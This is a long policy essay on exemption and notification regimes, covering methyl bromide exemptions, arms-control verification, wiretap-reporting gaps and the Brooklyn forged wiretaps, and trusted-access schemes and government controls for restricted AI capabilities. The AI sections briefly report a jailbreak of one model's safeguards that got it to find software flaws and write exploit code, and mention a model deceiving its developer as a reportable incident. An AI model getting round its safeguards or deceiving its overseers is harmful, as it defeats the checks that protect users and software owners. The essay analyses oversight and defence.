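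Some states see such voluntary measures as a distraction from proper verification. Negotiations on a system with inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some force, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain one month and a weapon the next, and a state can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. But the objection is weaker as a case against any inspection of declared sites, since large programmes need staff, buildings and test ranges that are hard to explain away.

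### Applying every year for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills almost everything in soil, so strawberry and tomato growers pumped it into fields before planting. It also destroys ozone. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with an exception for "critical uses".

A use was critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no alternative was technically and economically feasible. The applicant also had to be trying to reduce emissions and find substitutes. A government collected evidence from its growers and submitted a nomination for a stated crop and tonnage. A committee of specialists compared the claim with what growers did elsewhere and recommended an amount. All the treaty's members then decided. This process is much closer to prior authorisation than to notification.

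The protocol also has a true notification duty for emergencies. A country can use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the treaty's secretariat, and the experts judge afterwards whether the use met the criteria. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists the decision on emergencies alongside later ones on how countries must apply, report and account for what they used.

Members approved generous exemptions at first, allowing about 16,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, of which the United States received about 9,550. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), American agribusinesses pressed for the exemptions, while some other countries and environmental groups resisted them. Chemical companies said they could not foresee effective substitutes for every use in the near term. The rules were still being settled as the first applications came in, and the *Handbook on Critical Use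 Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005), from the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), was already a draft of version 4.0.

By 2016 the American allowance for methyl bromide had fallen to about 235 tonnes, less than 3% of the 2005 amount. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* put that year's exemption, the last the country sought, into American law. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2022 critical-use nominations for methyl bromide* (2022) and *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024) reviewed nominations from the few remaining applicants, and by 2024 the amounts came to a few dozen tonnes at most. Canada, one of the last applicants, has committed to submitting no nomination for 2026, according to a decision published by UNEP.

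These figures somewhat overstate the treaty's success. Companies had stockpiled the gas before the ban, and in 2006 the EPA said it might let them trade what they had made before 2005, so use in the first years did not depend only on new production. A larger gap is quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, meaning fumigation to stop pests from travelling with timber, grain or fruit. This use has its own exemption (EPA, 2006). Countries have to report the amounts each year but do not have to apply for them, and the world still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year this way.

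### Why one exception shrank

| Exception | Quantity limit | Expiry | Expert review of need | International inspection | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | One tonne per country | No | No regular review | Yes | Declared stocks can be checked; Syria hid other weapons for over a decade |
| Biological research and defence | No | No | No | No | 57% of parties had reported by September 2025; the Soviet programme went unreported |
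| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Set for each use | Yes | Yes | No | From about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to a few dozen |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | No | No | No | No | Still roughly 10,000 tonnes a year |

Expiry best explains the decline in critical uses of methyl bromide. Both methyl bromide exceptions fall under the same treaty, and governments report yearly on both. Only critical uses expired unless someone justified them again, and only they nearly disappeared. A strawberry grower who said in 2005 that no alternative existed had to say so again the next year to specialists who knew which growers had since managed without the gas.

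The comparison is imperfect because quarantine use is harder to change. An importing country may insist on methyl bromide, and the exporter cannot simply choose another treatment. Better substitutes for soil fumigation would also have reduced demand without any treaty, though growers had less reason to try them while methyl bromide was freely available. Expert review also matters because an expiry date does little if renewal is automatic. But the experts would have had much less influence if they could only comment on a permanent exemption.

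No comparable pressure applies to Schedule 1 facilities. A state declares its plans every year, but no outside panel asks whether it still needs to make nerve agents, and the 24 states that declared plans for 2026 can continue indefinitely. This is reasonable to defend, because a country that had to prove its need in detail might reveal which agents its masks do not stop.

Inspection seems to explain why other states can largely believe Schedule 1 declarations. If there have been no known diversions from the declared facilities, inspection cannot explain that, because a government planning a secret arsenal would be unlikely to use a building that contains OPCW monitoring instruments. Methyl bromide is an easy case in one respect, because growers wanted to keep using a legal product and had little reason to hide, whereas the states that worry arms controllers would never have submitted a nomination.

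### Weighing software

The inspector's sum in the nerve agent example works because a gram shipped to an ally is no longer in the store. But the weights of an AI model (its learned numbers) are a file, which can be copied without changing the original. An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint to confirm that the file on the declared server is the declared model, but this would not show whether copies exist elsewhere.

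A quantity limit is also hard to apply to AI models. One tonne is a sensible ceiling for nerve agents because more of the agent can kill more people. A single copy of a model can serve one user or, with enough chips, a million, and its owner can copy it in minutes. In this respect models are closer to the germs covered by the biological treaty, which a laboratory can regrow from one vial, and that treaty has no quantity limit.

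Training or running a large model takes chips, buildings and electricity, so inspectors could visit a declared data centre, count its processors and compare its power use with the work its operator reports. These checks would help with the largest projects but very little with a small model on an ordinary computer.

If customers can use a model only through a company's servers, the company can also log every request, much as instruments monitor a Schedule 1 plant. An outside inspector could then compare the logs with the declared purpose. But the inspector would depend on logs the company writes itself, and if the weights leave its servers, the company can't log how those copies are used.

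## Finding uses that were never notified

A police force that files its own notices can leave things out, as can an AI company that writes its own logs. However carefully a regulator reads the notices, they cover only the uses that someone reported. A register with 300 notices would look the same whether the police had used the power 300 times or 3,000 times.

To find uses that were never notified, the regulator needs a second record that someone keeps for a different reason. For example, a phone company keeps a record of a wiretap because its staff have to set it up, even if the prosecutor never reports it to the courts. The second record helps most when someone who wants to hide a use controls only one of the two.

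### Three times as many wiretaps

In 2015, Albert Gidari, the surveillance lawyer who later took part in the courts' study of their wiretap report, noticed that phone companies were counting far more wiretaps than the courts were. According to Just Security's *Wiretap Numbers Don’t Add Up*, the courts reported 3,554 for 2014, while AT&T, Sprint, Verizon and T-Mobile together reported 10,712. Gidari's *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* found a similar gap for 2015. The table combines these totals with later figures from U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*.

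| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps in the courts' first count | 3,554 | 4,148 |
| Wiretaps that the four carriers reported | 10,712 | 11,633 |
| Wiretaps reported to the courts late, by March 2016 | 866 | Not yet available |
| Extensions in the courts' report | 1,532 | 3,297 |
| Gap left after adding late reports and extensions | 4,760 | 4,188 |

Extensions could account for part of the gap. The courts count a wiretap once, no matter how often a judge extends it, while the carriers may count each 30-day extension as a new wiretap, though their reports do not make this clear. But this explanation does not fit the trend well. Between 2014 and 2015, the courts' figure for wiretaps and extensions together rose by 46%, while the carriers' total rose by only 9%. Perhaps judges failed to report many extensions in 2014, when the official number was unusually low.

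Differences in timing matter less. If a carrier sets up a wiretap in December 2014 and it ends in January 2015, the carrier counts it in 2014 and the courts count it in 2015. But the courts' 2014 figure also includes wiretaps that began in 2013, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

A single order can also go to several carriers, but Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up* responds that only a carrier that serves the phone has anything to set up, and that 96% of the wiretaps in 2014 were on mobile devices.

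One order may also cover several phones, which the carriers count separately, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Just Security argues that it cannot explain much, because an official table lists 3,552 devices or locations, about one per order. But the table seems to sort orders by type of location rather than count phones. In the version the courts published a year later, the categories for 2014 add up to 3,554, the number of orders, and one category is "multiple locations". The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says that it collects no statistics on the number of devices used with each order. An average of 1.8 phones per order in 2014 and 1.6 in 2015 would close the remaining gap. That is plausible for drug investigations, in which suspects often change phones, but nobody has published the real average.

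The carriers' figures need checking too. In 2012 Sprint disclosed 52,029 wiretap orders over five years, more than double the total in the official reports, according to IVN's *Numbers for Cellphone Wiretaps by Government Don't Add Up* (2012). That averages about 10,400 a year for one company, nearly as many as all four carriers reported for 2014. Sprint had probably changed how it counted. The carriers' totals also leave out smaller phone companies and online services. For 2015, Facebook reported 296 wiretap orders and Google reported 15.

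Only the 866 late reports are confirmed omissions from the courts' first count for 2014. The other 4,760 could be mostly a difference in counting or mostly wiretaps that no judge or prosecutor ever reported, so the comparison does not show that two-thirds of wiretaps went unreported. Some under-reporting is likely, since the courts' study found that some states refused to file.

The Administrative Office was reportedly investigating the gap in 2015. A year later Gidari told a reporter that "no one seems to have an adequate explanation", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *US wiretap figures don't match what the phone giants are saying*. In a later study, the courts acknowledged that the wiretap report was inaccurate, but no official body seems to have reconciled the two sets of figures since. The office could settle much of the question by asking the carriers for every order they received from one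 county in one month and looking for each in its own database.

The gap between the carriers' and the courts' counts has probably narrowed since then. Verizon's *Transparency Report* gives 687 wiretaps for 2024 and 605 for 2025. The courts counted 1,735 in 2025. If the carriers' total were still nearly three times that, it would be about 4,900, and Verizon's share would be only an eighth, which is surprisingly low for one of the three big national carriers. Verizon's figure fell 12% between the two years, half the official fall of 24%. This supports the Drug Enforcement Administration's explanation that a backlog of old cases had inflated the official figure for 2024.

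### The forged orders in Brooklyn

In 2015, carriers set up at least two wiretaps that no judge had approved. Tara Lenich, a senior prosecutor in Brooklyn, used them to listen secretly to a police detective she had dated and a colleague she believed was involved with him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment*, Lenich cut judges' signatures out of genuine documents and taped them onto forged orders. She sent seven forged orders to one phone company and 17 to another, each for 30 days of interception. She told colleagues that the wiretaps were part of a confidential investigation and told them not to listen.

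Lenich's scheme lasted nearly 18 months, from June 2015 to November 2016. Fisher (2016), in *Spurned Brooklyn Prosecutor in Love Triangle Tapped Detective's Phone*, reports that an investigator in the prosecutor's office became suspicious because the surveillance had gone on for more than a year, and reviewed the authorisations. In a later lawsuit, people whose calls Lenich had recorded alleged that the same investigator had accepted all 24 orders, although none had an original signature or a raised seal. If so, the office's checks failed on all 24 orders, and the unusual length of the wiretap exposed the scheme.

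Matching individual orders might have exposed her, but comparing the carriers' yearly totals with the courts' would not have, because two illegal wiretaps would not stand out in a total of 11,633. The first wiretap ended around December 2015, so a genuine judge would have had to report it by the end of January. A clerk with the phone company's list could then have found seven orders that no judge had reported, some months before the investigator became suspicious. The second wiretap would have been harder to catch this way, because it was still running at the end of 2015 and judges do not have to report a wiretap until the year after it ends.

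The clerk would also have had many false alarms. When hundreds of genuine orders reach the courts' office late, a forged one looks like more overdue paperwork. It would be quicker and more reliable for the phone company to send a copy of each order to the court that supposedly issued it. The judge named on Lenich's first order could have exposed the forgery within days. This check would slightly delay genuine wiretaps only if the company had to wait for an answer before starting.

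The lawsuit describes another missed chance to find unreported wiretaps. According to Rosenfeld and Garcia's *Class Action Complaint & Jury Demand* (2018), the courts received no prosecutor's report from the Brooklyn office for 2015 or 2016, though they had received reports for the years before and seem to have received one for 2017. The plaintiffs argue that complete reports would have listed two wiretaps that no judge had reported. One of them lasted about 484 days, whereas the office's wiretaps in 2014 averaged 62 days.

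This is convincing only if the office's reports would have included the forged wiretaps. Lenich supervised the office's wiretap operations and could have told whoever filled in the forms to leave out a confidential case. She had no such control over the phone companies' records. The city settled the lawsuit, so no court ruled on whether reporting would have exposed the scheme.

### Estimating how many are missing

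A regulator who can match individual entries can also estimate how many uses appear in neither record. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For two lists of uses, the formula is:

total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ number on both

Suppose police notify a regulator of 300 face-recognition searches in a year, the supplier's logs show 400, and 240 appear on both lists. The police notified 240 of the 400 logged searches, or 60%. If they notified the same share of all searches, the total is 300 ÷ 0.6, or 500. About 200 searches therefore went unnotified, of which 160 are in the logs and 40 are on neither list.

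The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that notified and unnotified searches are equally likely to appear in the logs. Deliberate misuse tends to break this assumption. An officer who wants to hide a search may send no notice and also use equipment that the supplier does not log. If there were 100 such searches beyond the 500, they would appear on neither list. The regulator would still estimate 500 searches when the true number was 600, and would put under-reporting at 40% instead of 50%.

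The estimate can also be too high if officers send notices mainly when the logging system is down, because few searches will then appear on both lists. Typing mistakes have the same effect. If wrong dates prevent the regulator from matching 24 of the 240 shared searches, the estimate rises to about 556, and the police appear to have hidden searches that they actually reported.

The two lists must also count the same thing over the same period. The wiretap figures cannot be used for this kind of estimate, because the carriers and the courts published totals without showing which orders appeared in both, and they may have counted different units. The audits of New York street stops are better suited to it, but a stop is missing from both records if the officer leaves the camera off and files no report.

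### Where else a second record can come from

Automatic logs are the most useful second record when the user cannot switch them off or edit them. They also cover harmless uses, so they give the regulator a fair sample to compare with the notices. But someone must decide in advance what to log. For example, the count of FBI searches left out uses of a filter for reading Americans' messages because the system did not classify them as searches.

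Customs filings can serve the same purpose for exports, since American officials can search them for covered chips that lack a BIS confirmation number. Import records in the buyer's country could reveal chips that the exporter described as something else, but that country's government may not want to share the records. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this difficulty by requiring both countries to declare a transfer.

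Whistleblowers can reveal uses that left no record, as defectors did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Their reports are a poor basis for estimating the total number of uses, because nobody knows how many uses had no witness willing to speak. The Brooklyn investigator could become suspicious without knowing about the love triangle, but not without access to the authorisations. A rule that confines a sensitive operation to one or two people therefore also removes potential witnesses.

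Notice to affected people creates a record outside the notifier's control, as the Riverside wiretap letters did. But someone who receives no letter cannot tell whether one was due. In May 2025 Senator Ron Wyden complained that the three big carriers had not notified senators of government demands for senators' data as required. AT&T replied that it had received no demands involving Senate offices since its current contract began in June 2024, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile, Verizon and AT&T under fire for lack of transparency on surveillance* (2025). If AT&T had regularly reported that it had received no demands, senators would have known its position earlier, though they would still have had to take its word.

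### Penalties for saying nothing

A second record raises the chance of discovery, but in the deterrence model, hiding a use must also have consequences once someone discovers it. Failing to file American wiretap reports has almost none. Stephen Smith, the retired magistrate judge, suggested that the Administrative Office at least name the cities and states that fail to report each year, according to The Markup's *U.S. Federal Study Shows That Police Surveillance Oversight is Outdated* (2022). This would cost little and might embarrass an elected district attorney, but the office would first have to know who had wiretaps to report.

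Even in Brooklyn, where the office sent no report for two years, the penalties were for the eavesdropping, and nobody seems to have been penalized simply for the missing reports. A judge sentenced Lenich to a year and a day in prison, according to *Former Brooklyn Assistant District Attorney Sentenced for Illegal Wiretapping Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Federal law also lets each victim of an illegal wiretap claim $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greater. The lawsuit's estimate was at least 700 victims besides the two targets. It settled for $3.2 million, according to *$3.2 Million Settlement Reached in Illegal Wiretap Class Action*, an announcement by the victims' lawyers, ECBAWM.

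Police commanders in southern Brooklyn disciplined officers who repeatedly failed to report stops, and filing improved while the discipline continued. The Czech face-recognition law goes further by making it an offence not to report the system's use, but no published case seems to have tested this yet.

Lawmakers can also make notice a condition of the exception. A chip exporter who skips the required notice loses the licence exception and has therefore exported without a licence. The exporter then faces the penalty for breaking the ban, so lawmakers do not have to create a separate penalty for failing to notify. The EU's AI Act does not clearly make notice a condition for live face recognition. If a judge approved a search and the police forgot to notify the regulators afterwards, the search was probably still lawful.

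If the stricter rule applied to police, a court might have to treat the rescue of a kidnapped child as the result of an illegal search because an officer forgot to file a form the next day. A judge could instead refuse a force's next application until it had filed its overdue notices. Prosecutors who want to extend an American wiretap already have to tell the judge what it has produced, and they have a strong reason to comply because the judge can refuse the extension. This approach works on forces that expect to apply again, but it would not have affected Lenich, who never applied to a judge.

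## Exceptions to restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities today

A judge can refuse a police force's next application until the force files its overdue notices. An AI company can act against a customer faster, by cutting off the customer's online access to its model. Anthropic and OpenAI use this control to run trusted access schemes, which give vetted users AI capabilities that the companies withhold from everyone else. These are mainly finding and exploiting software flaws and, at Anthropic, advanced biology.

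In these schemes the restriction is usually the company's own policy. Breaking into computers is a crime under American law, but Congress has not passed a law on which AI models a company must withhold. With wiretaps, Congress wrote the ban and a judge grants the exception that a prosecutor uses, whereas an AI company writes the ban, grants the exceptions, monitors how customers use them and charges those customers.

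Governments have restricted AI abilities directly in a few cases. The United States used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and Britain and the EU have passed bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children.

### Anthropic's filter and who may go around it

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky requests, while Mythos is only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

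The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A programmer who asks Fable to look for security holes in a company's own code may therefore be refused and need an exception to do ordinary work. Stricter classifiers give more people a good reason to apply for exceptions, which makes it harder to vet and monitor them all.

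The first exceptions came through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to help defenders find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic named 11 other organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and gave more than 40 others access to its model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Partners used the model to scan their own code and write patches, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

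Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such abilities. It can know 200 partners individually, but a scheme for hundreds of thousands has to rely on applications. Security teams now apply through a Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.2, several other models and "future models". Approval therefore seems to be given to the customer, whereas police in the EU need a new authorisation for each use of live face recognition.

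Life scientists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Their permitted uses are harder to define than those of security testers. A tester can show written permission from the owner of the target computer, but a biologist studying how a virus evades the immune system has no equivalent permission to show, so the reviewer has to judge the research and the laboratory instead. Anthropic's product page does not list which experiments qualify.

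By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. The customer does not control this record, but if investigators trace a break-in to a customer two months later, the relevant requests may be gone. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, and eligible ones in the cyber programme can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic plans to replace this concession with automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own systems. How well that works as a second record will depend on whether the customer can delete or edit the data before it is checked.

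### What OpenAI's customers must report

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes further tiers for people who do more to prove they are defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, reviewers may ask about an organisation's security skills and the work it wants to do, and approval is not automatic.

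OpenAI's contract for organisations allows only legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff. A customer may test a network with the network owner's consent, for example, but may not share its login or resell the service without written permission. Government agencies have a separate tier, which they may use to defend government systems and certain protected infrastructure but not for offensive operations.

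Customers must tell OpenAI about any material change to the information in their application, and failing to do so is a material breach of contract. They must also notify OpenAI immediately if they know of or reasonably suspect unauthorised use, including use for a purpose OpenAI has not approved. They do not have to report permitted uses, so a customer that follows the rules may never send anything after the application.

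The duty to report misuse makes sense, because an employer is well placed to notice that an employee has attacked the wrong company's network. But the contract gives the employer reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI may suspend the employer's access without a refund, and if others bring claims over the misuse, the employer must cover OpenAI's costs without the usual limits on liability. The contract does not guarantee leniency to a customer that reports itself. Reporting makes the loss L from the earlier model more likely, so the employer often loses less by staying silent, unless OpenAI would probably find out anyway.

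OpenAI's chance of finding out depends on how much it can see of who is using its models and why. Botcrawl, a security news site, reports that the company may limit access to its more permissive models when it can see little of either, such as when it stores no data or the customer uses another company's platform. But the contract provides for customers who access the scheme through Amazon's cloud service.

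| | Anthropic, security teams | Anthropic, life scientists | OpenAI, security teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations vetted through the Cyber Verification Program | Researchers vetted through the Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted organisations and individuals, with a separate government tier |
| Permitted uses | Defensive security work | Life-sciences research | Approved defensive work |
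| Records of use | 30 days by default, with exceptions | 30 days by default | May limit access where it cannot see the use |
| Reports the user owes | None on the product page | None on the product page | Changes to the application; suspected misuse |
| Reports to government | Significant misuse patterns, by voluntary promise | Significant misuse patterns, by voluntary promise | None in the contract |

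A company that sells access has a reason to approve a doubtful applicant or overlook a valuable customer's lapse. It also has reasons to be strict, because a serious attack using its model could cost it far more than losing one contract. Anthropic's conduct shows both pressures. It required 30-day retention for Fable despite acknowledging "real costs for us with customers", but later let some Mythos customers avoid retention.

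Outsiders cannot tell which pressure is usually stronger. Anthropic's product page and OpenAI's contract do not give the number of applicants refused, users suspended or misuses reported. A count of suspensions alone would not answer the question, just as a count of refused wiretap applications would not. Outside auditors would have to compare a sample of requests with customers' declared purposes.

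### What the statutes cover

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report to a government, but none requires notice each time a vetted customer uses a restricted capability.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | When due | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | European Commission | Within two weeks | Ordinary development |
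| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Incidents |
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model | State emergency services office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Internal use |
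| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Incidents |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's, which the legislature amended after the governor signed it, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In the EU notice, a company tells the Commission that a powerful model exists or soon will. The company could send this notice on time and then give any number of customers access to the model's most dangerous abilities without sending another. Similarly, the registration of a police face-recognition system contains no information about individual searches.

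California's summaries of risk from internal use come closest to covering an exception, because a company's own researchers may work with a model before its safeguards are finished and so can have more access than any outside customer. But the summaries are periodic, and they need not list who used the model or for what. They are also exempt from the state's public records law.

Incident reports to California would leave out much of the misuse that a trusted access scheme might produce. If a vetted security consultant used a restricted model to steal a rival firm's customer list, the consultant's employer may have to tell the AI company. The AI company would probably not have to report the theft to California, because the state's definition of a reportable incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm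 more likely.

California's SB 53 partly turns company policy into law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. If a company included its rules for trusted access in the framework, ignoring them could become illegal. That risk also gives the company a reason to describe the rules vaguely.

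It is too early to judge compliance. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until January 2027, and New York has not yet begun to collect reports.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, these provisions may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

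As written, the order provides for advance notice and lets officials test the model, but it gives them no means of stopping its release. Notice for chip exports is effective because officials have the power to object. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could also decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

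Ten days later, the government showed that it could also use export controls to stop a release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

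Anthropic says the government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same and that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a widely used product. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of what is publicly known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the government's action.

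The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless programming tasks. The company also promised to notify the government of significant misuse patterns and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

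This episode could make companies less frank in such notices. A company that expects a small finding to lead to an 18-day shutdown of its main product has a reason not to look hard for others. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a common severity scale. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If officials adopted a scale like this, a company could report a minor problem without expecting them to treat it as a major one.

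### Is it licensing?

The White House says it does not approve releases. An official told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of CNBC's July report. But people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was taking over the choice of who gets early access. One said the companies would need explicit approval for their partners.

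OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how notifying the government can turn into needing its permission. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Telling officials who has access is a form of notification, though it doesn't cover what those partners do. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, includes both statements and argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

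Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval. Just Security counters that the order could not have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is probably right about the order, but the June directive relied on export controls instead.

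For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary sense. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick then told the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreigners in the United States. The present arrangement is harder to classify because the public does not know whether developers can release a model if the government stays silent, though the developers themselves may know.

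The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent judgements. The list of trusted partners has caused similar uncertainty, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

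Some of this secrecy may be justified. If developers knew the exact test, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, as chip makers design products to fit under a performance limit. Details of the test might also help attackers. But neither reason justifies hiding the length of the review, how to appeal, or the number of models that officials have held back. The Center for American Progress warns that a secret list would let a president give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. Its example is hypothetical, but outsiders currently couldn't rule it out.

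The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, and Anthropic wants officials to have that power under a transparent process set by statute. Both object mainly to the lack of a procedure.

Another criticism is that American restrictions won't last long. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, responded that other countries "won't play by our rules". Once people can download a model this capable, nobody has to apply for access to it or notify anyone. In June, Anthropic had also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but it concluded that defenders should use the delay to fix their software. On that view, a trusted access scheme can succeed even if the restriction behind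 it lasts only a year.

### Testing for illegal images

People who test whether an AI model will produce sexual images of children may be committing a crime if it does, and no company can remove that legal risk for them. According to a UK government policy paper, developers therefore cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that protect testers they have authorised from prosecution for relevant offences. An earlier draft covered only investigations of "image-generators", the systems targeted by a new offence, but the government widened it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, who would be allowed to examine models before release. This permission does not by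 itself require developers to test their models. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, some campaigners thought the government should do more.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), an article by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 June as the date it would take effect, but that date does not seem to apply to every part. The official online text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), which contains the offence on image-generators in England and Wales, still marks the section as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The testers' defence also depends on regulations, so a charity that started testing before ministers made them would be taking a legal risk.

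This authorises a person or organisation in advance, and they may then run many tests. Ministers could use the regulations to require notice of each series of tests, or a yearly count. Keeping records is unusually awkward because the most direct proof of what a test produced is an illegal image. The earlier draft specifically allowed ministers to authorise testers to retain information. A tester could also delete the image and keep a written record of the request, the model version and the result.

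The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate such material leaves any defence to national law and does not require people who rely on one to give notice. A British minister will know who the authorised testers are, but in an EU country whose law offers a defence without prior registration, the authorities may not learn of a tester until the police find the images.

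## A notification scheme for sanctioned AI exceptions

A government that wanted vetted users to give notice when they rely on an exception to an AI restriction would have to decide what counts as one use, when notice is due, what it must contain, who receives it, what the recipient can do in response, and when the permission lapses. These choices are easier to judge with a particular user in mind.

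Suppose a public-health laboratory wants to know whether its vaccines and diagnostic tests would still work if a dangerous virus changed. The public version of a leading model may not help much. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which made it unsuitable for professional biology research. The laboratory therefore needs an exception.

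Britain is setting up a real laboratory with similar aims. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will use advanced models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly in credits and model access. The companies that would monitor such a laboratory may therefore also be its largest backers, which is a reason to send its notices to someone else as well.

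### One project, many sessions

A scheme could require notice for each user, each project or each request to the model. Approving users is simplest, but a laboratory approved once could work on anything for years. The regulator would learn as little from that approval as it does from a Prague airport permit that covers a year of scanning. Requiring notice of every request would produce thousands of messages that nobody would read.

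Tying an exception to a specific project is a workable middle course. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four risk levels. At the highest level, someone who wants to download the whole model must have a specific project that requires it. Someone who only uses the model through the developer's servers needs a good reason but not a specific project, because the developer can monitor their use and cut off access. A government could reasonably require a project in both cases, since a stated project also gives monitors something to compare the use with.

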